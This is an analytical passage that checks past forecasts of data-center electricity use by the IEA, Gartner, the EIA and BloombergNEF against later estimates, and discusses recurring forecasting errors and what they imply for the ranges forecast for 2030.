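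The IEA's forecast for US data centers in 2026 looks very accurate, but only because it started from too high a level and assumed too little growth, and the two errors roughly cancel. The IEA expected consumption to rise by 60 TWh, from 200 TWh in 2022 to 260 TWh in 2026. It now estimates that US data centers used only 154 TWh in 2023, which implies an increase of about 100 TWh in the three years to 2026.

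The IEA underestimated how much electricity AI would use. It started with the servers that Nvidia had shipped in 2023, which would use 7.3 TWh a year, and expected the AI industry's use to grow at least tenfold by 2026. Gartner's figure for this year is more than twice that minimum. But in the same chapter, the IEA overestimated how much electricity simple AI queries would need, because it underestimated how efficient they would become. It estimated that answering Google searches with AI would take almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. In April 2026, it estimated that answering all conventional internet searches with AI, not just Google's, would take less than 4 TWh.

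The summary on the IEA's website put the 2022 total at 460 TWh and said data centers could use "more than 1 000 TWh in 2026". That figure was the top of the forecast range and included cryptocurrency. To reach that level with cryptocurrency at 160 TWh, data centers would have to use at least 840 TWh this year, about 50% more than Gartner and the IEA now expect.

By mid-2024, the IEA was forecasting that data centers would use 1.5% to 3% of the world's electricity in 2026, according to Current±'s *Global electricity demand growth in 2024 to be highest in five years*. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* puts world consumption at about 29,600 TWh this year, so that range equals 445 to 890 TWh. Gartner's 565 TWh falls within it, but a range whose top is double its bottom is easy to get right two years ahead.

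### What did Gartner mean by 500 TWh?

In November 2024, Gartner forecast that data centers would need 500 TWh a year by 2027 "to run incremental AI-optimized servers". Its June 2026 forecast has AI-optimized servers using 258 TWh in 2027. The older figure is almost twice the newer one, but the two probably don't measure the same thing.

Gartner described the 500 TWh as 2.6 times the 2023 level, which puts 2023 use at about 192 TWh. The growth rates in its June release imply that AI-optimized servers used 52 TWh in 2024. Either Gartner has since cut its estimate of past use by well over two-thirds, or it has changed what it counts.

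The chart title in the 2024 release refers to "AI Data Centers", so the 500 TWh might include cooling. If so, the comparable figure from the June forecast, including a proportional share of infrastructure, is about 395 TWh, and the gap shrinks to 27%. The 2023 level still looks too high, because the IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centers used only about 100 TWh even in 2024.

"Incremental" would normally mean electricity use added since some earlier date. The chart starts in 2022, but the IEA's figures imply that all data centers together added only about 40 TWh in 2023, so that meaning doesn't explain the 192 TWh either.

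The numbers fit best if Gartner meant all servers, including conventional ones. The June forecast puts electricity use by all servers at 458 TWh in 2027, and its growth rates suggest roughly 215 to 220 TWh in 2023. Nothing in the wording supports this reading, so the fit may be a coincidence. The release is also inconsistent elsewhere. It mentions growth of up to 160% "over the next two years", but 160% growth is a 2.6-fold increase, which the release gives for the four years from 2023 to 2027.

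It would therefore be unfair to call the 500 TWh forecast for 2027 a miss, and that year hasn't happened yet. If Gartner did mean AI-optimized servers alone, its later figures imply that its starting estimate was far too high and its growth forecast too low. It expected use to grow 2.6-fold in four years and now expects fivefold growth in three.

In the same release, Gartner predicted that power shortages would limit new data centers from 2026. Its analyst's comments in June give this some support, but they are Gartner's assessment of its own prediction.

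### One year of the IEA's 2025 projection

The IEA's April 2025 projection for 2030 implied that data centers would use about 476 TWh in 2025 if their consumption grew at a constant rate. The agency now estimates that they used 485 TWh, 2% more, and says the year's 17% growth was in line with its projections.

This is a weak test because the projection and the estimate come from the same model, so an error in, say, assumed server utilization would affect both. The IEA (2026) also notes that the big cloud companies had not yet reported their 2025 electricity use when it made the estimate. Gartner's estimate of 15.5% growth is some outside support.

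A year is also too short to separate good forecasts from bad ones. Extending the previous five years' growth of 12% a year would have given 465 TWh for 2025, only 4% below the IEA's estimate. For 2030, the same method gives about 820 TWh, well below every forecast in the earlier ranking.

### Did the EIA's projections run low?

The 2025 edition of the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* projected a share of commercial electricity for computing that looks low next to the 2026 edition. The newer edition projects that servers alone will use a larger share in 2050 than the 2025 edition projected for all computing.

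Its estimate of recent use was probably low as well. The older edition put computing at 8% of commercial electricity in 2024, or a little under 120 TWh. Based on Berkeley Lab's figures, servers alone probably used about 115 TWh that year, which leaves almost nothing for office PCs and monitors.

The EIA says it adjusts its projections to match total commercial electricity use, which already includes AI and cryptocurrency mining. This makes the starting total correct. But if the EIA attributes too little of that total to computing, it counts the remaining computing use in categories that grow more slowly, and the projection falls further below actual use each year. It is too early to check either edition's projection for 2050.

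### Recurring errors and the 2030 forecasts

The oldest error, which produced the worst overestimates, is to assume that electricity use will follow something easier to count, such as data traffic. Forecasters who count servers avoid this error, but they can still go wrong by assuming that past efficiency trends will continue. The plateau in electricity use during the 2010s made flat use seem normal, but it was a poor guide to the years after 2018.

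New uses are harder to allow for. Few people in 2018 could have estimated the electricity use of chatbots, and the IEA's January 2024 forecast of tenfold growth in AI's electricity use must have seemed bold at the time. Forecasts can be too low because they miss new uses or too high because they miss efficiency gains, so past errors don't support a standard correction in either direction. Dividing every alarming forecast by eight to correct for mistakes like Mills's would have produced very poor estimates since 2020.

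Counting the same project twice is probably a serious problem now, but there is no real track record to judge it by, because the surge in grid connection requests is too recent for anyone to know how many projects developers will complete. Duplicates are hard to find because proposals are often confidential and speculative, according to Sattler's *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data* (2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The IEA reports that developers in China have already canceled a large number of data center projects.

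The closest precedent for today's 2030 forecasts is the IEA's January 2024 base case, which was about 13% too high. It counts roughly the same things once cryptocurrency is removed, but it looked only two to three years ahead, compared with about four for the 2030 forecasts. An error of that size in either direction would give a 2030 range of 840 to 1,070 TWh around the IEA's April projection and 1,060 to 1,360 TWh around Gartner's 1,200 TWh. The two ranges barely overlap, so at least one of these forecasts will probably have a larger error than the IEA's 2024 forecast did.

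One case is too few to establish a typical error, and the longer horizon and recent revisions suggest that larger errors are likely. Gartner's last two forecasts for 2030 are 980 TWh and over 1,200 TWh, so at least one of them will be off by 10% or more. Forecasts for later years have changed more. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December 2025 and 194 GW in July 2026. Even if actual demand falls halfway between the lowest and highest of these forecasts, both will be off by over 40%.
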